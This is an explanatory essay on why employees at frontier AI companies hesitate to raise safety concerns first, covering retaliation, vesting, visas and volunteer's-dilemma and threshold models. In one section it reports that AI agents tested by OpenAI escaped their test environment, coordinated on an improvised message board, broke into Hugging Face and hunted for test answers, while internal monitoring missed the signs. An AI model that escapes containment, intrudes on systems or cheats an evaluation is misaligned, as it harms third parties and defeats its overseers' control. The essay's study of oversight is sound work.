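# Raising safety concerns alone in AI companies, and the problem of who speaks first

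## What it means to raise a safety concern alone

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Sometimes a person who works at one of them comes to believe that a model, a test or a planned release is dangerous. Raising a safety concern alone means raising it before any colleague has openly done so. The person who goes first runs most of the risk of retaliation, which can range from exclusion at work to dismissal. If the warning is sound, everybody benefits, including colleagues who had the same worry and kept quiet.

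The subject reached a wider public in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious risks. In 2025, US senators from both parties introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) traces the campaign for legal protection partly to the OpenAI episode.

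### Why employees see a danger first

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier company's practices is what the company chose to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index on which the major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. Bullock and Arnold add that the people who built a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to spot its dangers. Outside audits and incident reports could tell outsiders more, but in mid-2025 the United States had made few of them compulsory. Insiders are still useful in heavily regulated markets such as securities, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

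In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with its usual safeguards off, in an environment it believed was sealed. The agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged messages on an improvised board and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

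People inside OpenAI had seen parts of this weeks earlier. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the message board, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The security team opened an incident on July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Testing resumed, and within days the agents were running code on Hugging Face's machines.

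Outsiders learned of all this in stages. On July 16 Hugging Face, the victim, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before its staff knew whose model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The late-May sighting became public only on August 26, in OpenAI's technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published an independent analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both the May sighting and the June alert.

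In late September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (syndicated in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The story relies on unnamed staff and on messages the reporters saw, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI's spokesman did not dispute the emails in the reply the paper printed. He said that the company took any such concern seriously and had internal channels for it.

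Employees do not see everything, however. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. OpenAI had already disclosed part of that activity, but researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Inside the company, different people knew different parts of the story. One team had seen the message board, another ran the response in July, and two employees had a general worry about monitoring. Anyone who knows only one part has to guess whether it is a nuisance or the start of something serious, and the earlier they speak, the more they have to guess.

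### The routes open to an employee

The simplest option is for an employee to raise the concern internally, with managers, a safety committee or the board. The employee can explain it in full because these people are already allowed to see confidential material. Managers then know exactly who is worried, and the public does not hear about the concern. The two OpenAI emails were internal concerns.

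A report to a regulator can include the same confidential detail, and can sometimes be made anonymously. Others won't see it unless officials act on it, and it requires an agency with the power to act. Bommasani and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products comply with the law. Bullock and Arnold judged in 2025 that the United States government had almost no powers to gather information about AI.

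Going to the press makes the details public, including what the emails said, who answered them, and what happened next. A reporter can withhold the source's name, but that protects the source less than it might seem, because the executives who received those two emails know who wrote them.

Someone who resigns with a public warning reveals their name and their judgement that things are going badly, but may disclose no inside facts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* recounts that a researcher left Anthropic after the Hugging Face hack with dire warnings about where the technology was heading, and that lawmakers took notice. Listeners learn from such a warning how alarmed an informed person is, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

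A joint letter is good evidence of how widely a worry has spread. KJZZ reports that more than a thousand staff members of leading AI companies signed one in July 2026 that called for slower development of the most advanced systems. But a text that a thousand people can sign will usually be general, so it is poor evidence about any particular model. Someone also has to write the first draft and show it to the first colleague, and at that moment the organiser is as alone as anyone who raises a concern individually.

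Employees often take these routes in order. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, a review of research on a field with long experience of the problem, describes people who start with internal channels and turn to supervisory authorities, or sometimes the media, when ordinary governance seems to have failed. Whether someone is first therefore depends on the audience, since the tenth person to complain to a manager can be the first to call a journalist. Employees told The New York Times that OpenAI staff had been raising concerns about model testing for months. Some staff talk to outsiders as part of their job. For example, two of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled information, which they called a pretext.

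### Whistleblowing, and why AI cases fit it badly

Much of this is usually called whistleblowing. Researchers mostly follow Near and Miceli (1985), who define it as a current or former member of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to a person or body that may be able to do something about them. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of what makes people willing to report, calls this definition widely used and accepted.

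Scholars have disagreed about whether a report must leave the organisation to count as whistleblowing. King (1999) contrasts Near and Miceli, who include internal reports, with Farrell and Petersen, who in 1982 limited the term to information that reaches outsiders. The two OpenAI employees blew the whistle under the wider definition when they emailed their executives, but under the narrower one only when they talked to a newspaper, after the damage had occurred.

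The bigger difficulty is that *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) models the decisions of members "who believe they have evidence of organizational wrongdoing", according to its abstract. An accountant who finds forged invoices fits this description. The fraud has happened, it is illegal, and a second accountant can check the invoices. An employee with a safety concern at an AI company often lacks evidence this solid.

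The conduct that worries an employee may be legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine safety test shows that a new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is unlawful. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that a company may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy.

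Read broadly, Near and Miceli's wording covers the imagined company, since lying about a safety test is immoral whether or not it is illegal. But if the company published the results honestly, released the model anyway and argued that the risk was acceptable, an employee who objected would have no hidden practice to disclose. The objection would be an opinion, perhaps a very well-informed one, that the company was making a terrible mistake.

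The harm also tends to lie in the future. A complaint about weak monitoring at OpenAI was only a prediction until the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, when it began to seem like evidence. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. The company did control how it ran its tests, but before the attack an employee could say only that this way of running them might one day go wrong.

The risk is also a matter of judgement, and experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. The OpenAI staff who looked into the June 27 alert saw signs of trouble and concluded that the test could continue. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but a log file doesn't settle whether to stop a test the way a forged invoice settles whether there was fraud. A colleague who reads the same log and isn't worried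 may be sincere. This makes the AI employee easier to dismiss as a worrier than the accountant is.

Broader definitions of whistleblowing help somewhat. According to *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International includes hazardous activities in its definition. Whistleblowing then covers the disclosure of practices that an insider believes are illegal, immoral or dangerous, which includes the two OpenAI emails. It still doesn't cover a public warning, in which an insider says there is a danger without revealing any particular wrongdoing. Bullock and Arnold also caution that a very broad statute could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors.

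### Waiting for others, and what "can be expected" means

Suppose the heating fails in a block of flats, and the landlord ignores single complaints but would give way to ten. Every tenant wants the heating back, but each knows that the first to complain may be seen as a troublemaker when the lease comes up for renewal, and that a repair will also warm the flats of those who never complained. So they all wait, and the heating stays off. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if enough people acted, but each person does better by leaving it to others. Employees who share a worry about a model can find themselves in the same position, with their jobs at risk instead of their leases. The analogy is imperfect because a regulator needs only one copy of a damning test result. Even then, each employee may hope that somebody else will send it, and game theorists have formal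 models of this kind of waiting.

Whether anyone in that position can be expected to speak could mean whether they are likely to, or whether we may demand it of them and blame them if they stay silent. We can answer the first question by observing how often people who saw a danger reported it and what made them more or less willing. The second is a moral question, and its answer depends on how grave the danger is, how much the person would lose by speaking and whether speaking would do any good.

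What we may demand of people can differ from what we expect them to do. *Reporting Misconduct of a Coworker to Protect a Patient* observes that health workers who do nothing about a colleague's harmful conduct may be breaking a basic commitment of their profession, but that those who do report it are typically harassed and mistreated. So we may demand that a nurse report such conduct while fearing that many nurses will keep quiet. Conversely, an engineer with savings and a strong temper may be quite likely to resign in public, though nobody had any right to require it.

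A severe penalty makes people less likely to speak, and it also weakens the case for demanding that they do. The silence of colleagues may well make each person less likely to speak too, but it is a poor excuse for staying silent, because if nobody else is going to report a danger, the one person who knows about it has more reason to do so.

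## What the first person to speak stands to lose

How much an employee risks by speaking first depends on their contract, their savings, sometimes their visa, and how the company reacts. Retaliation causes some of the losses, but others, such as lawyers' fees and lost sleep, come even if every manager behaves well.

### The kinds of cost

The most obvious risk is dismissal. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, so the company can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. Some laws forbid employers to dismiss people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, but an employer that breaks these laws is unlikely to admit its motive. It will cite poor performance or careless handling of documents, and sometimes those criticisms will be accurate. The former employee then has to prove the manager's motive.

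Managers can also punish someone without firing them. Denying a promotion leaves no evidence of retaliation, because most candidates in any round miss out for ordinary reasons. A transfer is nearly as hard to challenge. In the discussion of its appeal *Call on AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders, described a familiar pattern in which the company moves the person who complained and leaves those responsible for the misconduct where they are.

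Losing a project can hurt more at a frontier AI company than elsewhere, because so much of the work is secret. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder Karl Koch, host Nathan Labenz recalled a former OpenAI employee saying he often couldn't tell the person beside him what he was working on. Under such secrecy, an employee who leaves a project stops seeing the test results and can't tell whether anyone fixed the problem. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and he says the company dropped him from the testing programme because he took his concerns to its board.

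The first person to speak can lose the goodwill of colleagues, who leave them out of conversations or treat their every question as an accusation. Health workers similarly harass people who report one of their own. At an AI company, colleagues may also have money at stake, since a warning that delays a release can lower the value of everyone's shares. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries and found that at least 47% had faced a loss of social standing that weighed against speaking. They expect this loss to be large in AI, where people tend to know one another.

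An employee can face legal bills before anyone sues, because they need a lawyer to explain which documents they may keep, whom they may tell and what their contract forbids. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide by someone who describes a threat from the leader of an AI company, says that large law firms kept turning the writer away. An executive had apparently consulted each firm first, which gave the firms a conflict of interest. The writer hired a smaller firm and paid from savings. Readers can't check this one person's account, because it names neither the company nor the firms. Labenz says that AIWI connects insiders with organisations that provide free lawyers, and that it can sometimes arrange money for legal costs.

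Speaking first does more damage to a person's job prospects in a small industry. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a researcher who wants to keep doing the same work has few other places to apply. A hiring manager may admire the person's courage and still prefer a candidate who has never taken a concern to a board. Winning in court doesn't necessarily help. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won both legal cases he brought and received about £10,000, but he was still unemployed when AIWI published his story.

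Foreign staff can lose the right to stay in the country. The H-1B visa, which many skilled workers in the United States hold, depends on a job with a sponsoring employer. When the job ends, the holder generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave. If finding work takes six months, a citizen runs down their savings, but an H-1B holder may have to move a family abroad.

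Speaking first can also strain a person's health, just when they have to think most carefully about what to say and to whom. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, 13 of whom reported stress-related problems such as panic attacks, insomnia and anxiety. We can't tell from that figure how many would have fallen ill anyway. But Beri and Baker had the impression from their own cases that whistleblowers were often highly distressed, and they suspect this led some to make poor decisions, such as failing to seek anonymity.

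### How shares raise the price

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which employees come to own gradually on a vesting schedule. Suppose a company promises a new engineer shares worth $2.4 million, spread evenly over four years. Under a common arrangement, she owns none of them until she has worked there for a full year. She then receives $600,000 worth at once, and another $50,000 worth every month after that. The amount she would lose if the company dismissed her therefore depends heavily on the date.

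| Month of dismissal | Shares she keeps | Shares she loses |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $0 | $2,400,000 |
| 13 | $650,000 | $1,750,000 |
| 24 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 36 | $1,800,000 | $600,000 |

An engineer who notices something alarming in her tenth month therefore has a strong reason to say nothing until her twelfth. Two months can be too long to wait. Labenz recalls that about six months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch, and he says such gaps have since shortened. Some companies have shortened or dropped the initial waiting period, which removes the incentive to hold out for one particular date but leaves the rest of the schedule in place.

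The table also assumes a constant share price. Companies usually promise a set number of shares, and the share price of a successful AI company can rise fast. If the price triples by month 24, our engineer stands to lose $3.6 million, which may be many times her salary.

She may not be able to sell even the shares she owns. Shareholders in a private company usually need its consent to sell, and staff often have to wait for a sale that the company organises, where it may also be able to decide who takes part. So an engineer with $1.2 million on paper may be unable to use it to pay a lawyer, and after she leaves she still depends on the goodwill of the company she criticised. Staff at Google and Meta can sell more easily because shares in those companies trade publicly. Under OpenAI's former non-disparagement agreements, staff could lose even vested shares, though The Information reports that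 the company has removed this policy. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign.

When much of a family's wealth is in one company, speaking up can cost them money even if nobody retaliates, because a successful warning that delays a profitable model also lowers the value of the speaker's stake.

The engineer loses less if she can quickly find a rival that wants to hire her, since it will probably offer her shares of its own. But she will receive those shares at today's price and on a new vesting schedule, so she won't recover the gains she made by joining the first company early.

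### How often employers retaliate

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports. They found retaliation in 17 cases and couldn't rule it out in three more, which puts the rate of retaliation in their sample at 57–67%.

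They also found that fear of retaliation had weighed against speaking in at least 13 of the 30 cases (43%). In another 12 they couldn't tell, so fear was a factor in 13 of the 18 cases with clear evidence. Because everyone in the sample eventually spoke, these figures show that fear is common among people who overcame it, but not how many others it silenced.

Researchers have long quoted a higher rate of retaliation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied corporate fraud in the United States and reported that 82% of employee whistleblowers lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. The percentage is based on only 17 people, as Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, so it represents 14 of them. It also relies partly on the whistleblowers' own accounts. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes an earlier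 version of the study, in which the whistleblowers "alleged" this treatment.

Dey and colleagues used court papers and other records to follow a far larger group of up to 1,168 whistleblowers. These people had filed lawsuits between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered.

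| | Beri and Baker: 30 notable cases | Dey and colleagues: fraud lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% | 79% |
| Dismissal | 20–30% | more than a third |
| Harassment | 27–37% | about 16% |
| Threats | 13–23% (death threats only) | about 10% |

The figures in the right-hand column are what employees claimed in lawsuits, and someone suing an employer has every reason to mention retaliation. According to the same lawsuits, companies usually ignored the original complaint and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases.

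Ordinary workplaces look much safer. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, which CFA Institute summarises, 45% of American workers had seen wrongdoing, and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had faced retaliation. These figures are old, and the retaliation rate had risen by nearly half since 2009.

The rates differ mainly because the researchers counted different people. Lists of notable cases include whistleblowers whose complaints led to a fight, and never those whose manager quietly fixed the problem. The fraud lawsuits also leave out most complaints that were resolved peacefully, since few people sue an employer that listened. A workforce survey can include the employee who told a supervisor about a colleague's false expenses and heard nothing more about it. Such reports are common and mostly harmless to the person who makes them, so they lower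 the average.

The 22% has its own bias, however, because employees can often guess which reports will anger their managers, and many keep those reports to themselves. In the same survey, 46% of the people who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent gave fear of retaliation as a reason. In a company of 1,000 typical workers, about 64 would have reported wrongdoing and said they suffered for it, and about 72 would have stayed silent at least partly out of fear. We can't know from the survey what would have happened to those 72 if they had spoken, but on average they would probably have fared worse than the people who did.

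Which retaliation rate applies to an AI employee therefore depends on what they plan to do. Someone who asks a manager whether a test is safe is closer to the ordinary worker in the survey, but if they tell a newspaper that the company ignored the answer, they are closer to the notable cases, and retaliation is more likely than not.

The long-term damage seems milder than one would expect from the retaliation rates. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar positions at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or roughly $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average wait for a new job was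 about a year, 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one, and about a third changed industry.

These findings are less reassuring for an AI researcher than for a hospital clerk. Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood. An engineer who forfeits $1.2 million in shares and stays in the same house would show no loss on this measure, although the shares are worth about 185 years of the average income loss they found. The whistleblowers they studied could also expect a reward of around $140,000, because they had exposed fraud against the government. A person who warns that a model is dangerous will usually have no such claim. A one-year wait for a new job is also far longer than the 60 days an H-1B holder has, though an AI engineer may well find work faster than most.

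### What AI insiders expect

AIWI has anonymously surveyed people inside frontier AI companies about speaking up. It sent links for each company through its network, and later added a public call. According to Koch, who described the results while the survey was still open, about half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% didn't know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have.

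These percentages should be read with caution because people who answer a survey from a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried, or more distrustful of their employer, than the colleagues who ignore it. Every respondent doubted that the government would understand a report or act on it, so the sample is likely to be small or made up of people who think alike. Koch's figures are good evidence that some people inside the companies hold these views, but a poor guide to how many do. In a further survey, designed with Coventry University, AIWI plans to screen out impostors by asking questions that only real employees could answer. That will help with false responses, but it won't bring in the people who choose not to take part.

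The comments may be more useful than the percentages. One respondent expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channels, and thought open retaliation such as dismissal less likely. Another didn't know the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. This discomfort may be reasonable. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign to get whistleblowing policies published, cites a former insider who said managers would automatically learn if an employee had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, taking the training can reveal that an employee at that company is worried before they report anything.

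### How the cost falls for those who follow

Several of these losses should shrink once somebody else has spoken. This is an inference from how each loss arises, because the retaliation rates above don't separate first speakers from later ones.

The first person to speak has to find out things that the second can learn from the first, such as what the policy allows, which lawyers have no conflict of interest and whether anyone on the board reads email from staff. If the two share a lawyer and their evidence, each may also pay less in legal fees.

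The first speaker is also the easiest to dismiss as a worrier. If half of the insiders in AIWI's survey doubt their own judgement of risk, their managers can doubt it too. A second engineer who reads the same log and reaches the same conclusion makes both of them more credible. The second engineer also gives the first someone to talk to, which matters a good deal to a person the rest of the team avoids.

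A company also finds it harder to single out one person when several have raised the same concern. Three dismissals after three similar complaints would look like a purge to a journalist or a court, whereas a single dismissal can pass for an ordinary staffing decision. Being one of several also protects people who want to stay anonymous. AIWI lists a February 2026 press report, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to the report, the tool had access to internal messages and documents, and the team compared these with news articles to see which employees could have known the leaked information. If only one employee has ever complained about a subject, the company can probably guess the source of a leak about it without such a tool.

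The shares and the visa are different, because speaking later reduces only the chance of losing them. Suppose our engineer is in month 24, with $1.2 million of shares still to vest. If she has a 30% risk of dismissal as the first speaker, her expected loss is $360,000. If she has a 10% risk as the third, it is $120,000. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a third speaker who is dismissed still loses the full $1.2 million and, if she is on an H-1B visa, has the same 60 days to find a new sponsor.

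The first named critic gets most of the public attention, which can lead to a new career. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing helped the person's career in 17–30% of their cases, and three of the six named whistleblowers whom AIWI profiled went on to found organisations that hold AI companies to account. The third engineer to sign a complaint can't count on the same benefit, and may even face a harsher response than the first if managers who dismissed one complaint start to see an organised campaign.

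## Why each employee waits for someone else

Speaking second is usually less risky than speaking first, and if one warning is enough, a colleague's warning does as much good as an employee's own. So each employee may have good reason to wait, even when all of them want somebody to speak.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the simplest game of this kind. Suppose that N employees have seen the same alarming test result, and that one report to the board would stop the release. Each employee gains U if at least one of them reports the result, and additional reports bring no further gain. Everyone who reports it loses K, which is less than U. They all decide simultaneously, without consulting one another.

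An employee who knew that a colleague would speak would stay silent and get U without losing K. If she knew that nobody else would speak, she would do so herself, because U − K is better than nothing. Her best choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do. Diekmann contrasts this with other social traps, in which each person does better by leaving the work to others, whatever the others do.

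The group does best if exactly one person speaks. This is also an equilibrium, meaning nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. But there are N such equilibria, one for each employee, and nothing in the game determines which employee speaks. A company can settle this by making one named person responsible for reporting such results. If it doesn't, and the employees are all alike, the natural equilibrium to look at is the one in which each stays silent with the same probability, q.

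In that equilibrium an employee must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, because if either were better, everyone would choose it. Speaking gives her U − K for certain. Silence gives her U unless all N − 1 colleagues are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). The two are worth the same when

U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

which simplifies to q^(N−1) = K/U. The chance that any one employee stays silent is therefore

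q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

and the chance that all N of them do is q^N, or

(K/U)^(N/(N−1))

If speaking costs half of what each person gains, the formulas give these results:

| Employees who know | Chance that a given one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% |

In this game, a hundred witnesses are more likely to all stay silent than two are. As the group grows, each person speaks less often, by just enough to keep the chance that all her colleagues stay silent at K/U, or 50% here. For nobody to speak, she must stay silent too, which she almost always does in a large group, so the chance of total silence rises towards 50% but never exceeds it. Diekmann connected this outcome with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had observed among bystanders. *Let George Do It*, a later paper on the game,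 quotes a similar claim that Mancur Olson made in 1965, that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of something they would all share.

What an employee loses by speaking up can matter more than the number of witnesses. Among ten employees, the chance that nobody speaks up is 78% if doing so means losing 80% of the benefit, but only 8% if it means losing 10%. A company that wants to hear bad news would do better to protect employees who report it than to worry about how many witnesses there are.

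Everyone does badly in this equilibrium. Speaking and staying silent are worth the same on average, so each employee can expect U − K, which is what each would get if all N of them spoke.

### What people do when they play for money

Economists have tested these formulas by paying people to play the game. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) used groups of two to twelve in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each player received 1 if anyone in the group volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, so K/U was a quarter.

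People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer at all, the opposite of the formula's prediction. The table compares the formula with a statistical model fitted to the experiment's data in *Application*, an online re-analysis. The last column is calculated from the fitted rates, not counted from actual groups.

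| Group size | One person volunteers: formula | One person volunteers: fitted | Nobody volunteers: formula | Nobody volunteers: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Goeree and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people usually choose the option that pays more, but sometimes choose the other one. Under the formula, each person in a group of twelve volunteers only 12% of the time, so erratic choices add more volunteers than they remove. Because one volunteer is enough, even a small increase in volunteering makes it much less likely that no one volunteers.

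Their participants played 20 rounds and could learn from experience, but an employee may face the choice once in a career. In *Yes, I’ll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play a single round for a benefit of €10 each. For some, volunteering cost €5, the same cost-to-benefit ratio as in the first table above. In groups of three, 31% volunteered, close to the formula's 29%. In a group of about 100, 21% volunteered, while the formula gives less than 1%.

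Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. The groups of three had one only 67% of the time, and 41% when volunteering cost €8. The higher cost made no clear difference in larger groups, although Kopányi-Peuker tested only two groups of 39 and two of about 100.

Players do wait when they have time. Kopányi-Peuker describes a 2017 experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave three-person groups two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those the volunteer came forward only in the last moments. These players could see the deadline, whereas an employee who plans to speak just before a launch may find that the company has moved it earlier.

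Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, ran the game as an ordinary job. They hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate web forum comments for hate speech, then asked for one volunteer in each team to rate 30 more. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the team received a bonus of 90 cents. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When the bonus depended only on a worker's own choice, 68% did the extra work, so some people left the work to others when they could.

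Workers who thought a teammate would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves. The game rewards the opposite, since someone who is sure a teammate will volunteer can collect the bonus without volunteering. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people volunteer because they don't want to look selfish to their employer or to themselves. Willing people may also assume that others are equally willing.

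In a follow-up with 338 people, the researchers told some workers that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among these workers, 72% volunteered in teams of three and 55% in teams of 30. Among those told that the ratings mattered, 73% volunteered in teams of three and 64% in teams of 30, a gap that could be due to chance. Hillenbrand and colleagues infer that people think less about team size when the work has a purpose. This is plausible, but the experiment had only about 85 people per condition, too few to show that the 17-point gap in the first group was really larger than the 9-point gap in the second.

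In all these experiments, volunteers gave up a few euros or about fifteen minutes, and nobody could punish them afterwards. The experiments are good evidence that people come forward more readily than self-interest predicts when little is at stake, but they don't show that a fifth of engineers would risk $1.2 million in shares. The players also knew that one volunteer would be enough, which an employee with a safety concern rarely knows.

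### When one voice is not enough

A board can ignore one engineer more easily than three. Suppose that a company will stop a release only if at least three members of a team speak up. Stopping it is worth 10 to each member of the team. Speaking costs 8 for someone who does it alone, but 3 for someone who has company. One member's payoff then depends on how many colleagues speak:

| Colleagues who speak | Payoff if she stays silent | Payoff if she speaks |
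|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 or more | 10 | 7 |

If everyone is silent, an employee who speaks up alone loses 8 and changes nothing, so they all stay silent. This is worse than the volunteer's dilemma, where an employee who was sure her colleagues would stay silent would speak up herself.

It is also stable for exactly three people to speak. Each of them has a payoff of 7, and if one withdrew, the release would go ahead and she would get 0. A fourth colleague would rather stay silent, because the release will stop anyway and joining would cut her payoff from 10 to 7. The whole team prefers this outcome to everyone staying silent, but to reach it, two people must accept a loss before a third can gain by speaking.

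The employees could all agree to speak together, and none would then gain by breaking the agreement, but they would first have to trust one another. In a team of three, where each member decides independently, a member is better off speaking only if she thinks each of the other two is at least 61% likely to speak. Three people who would all gladly speak if the others did may therefore stay silent because each thinks the others are only 50% likely to speak. Mistaken beliefs about colleagues can do a lot of harm, and an information escrow, which holds reports back until enough of them match, can remove some of the risk.

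People may be more willing to act when a group needs several of them. Kopányi-Peuker reports that Murnighan and colleagues gave students hypothetical scenarios in 1993 and found that more of them said they would volunteer when the group needed more volunteers. The students received no money for their choices, so this is weak evidence about what people would do when volunteering requires a real sacrifice.

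The fourth colleague's reluctance also depends on everybody knowing that three is enough. In practice nobody knows how many are enough, so another name may always help. This may be part of why more than a thousand people signed the joint letter of July 2026. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) describes a version of Diekmann's game in which the burden of volunteering falls steeply with each additional volunteer. If that burden is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to succeed.

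### Thresholds, and what silence reveals

The members of that imaginary team all had the same amount to lose by speaking. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, started from the differences between people. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person stands to gain more than they lose by joining them. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, an engineer on an H-1B visa will probably have a higher threshold for speaking than a citizen with savings.

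Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The riot ends with one rioter, although 99 of the 100 people are the same as before.

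The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the chain stops when F(r) = r. The average threshold barely enters into this. In another of Granovetter's examples, 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is just under about 12.2, roughly six people end up rioting. If it is just over that, nearly all of them do.

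Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Likewise, if a hundred employees at one AI company sign a letter and a single researcher resigns from another, the two workforces may be almost equally worried.

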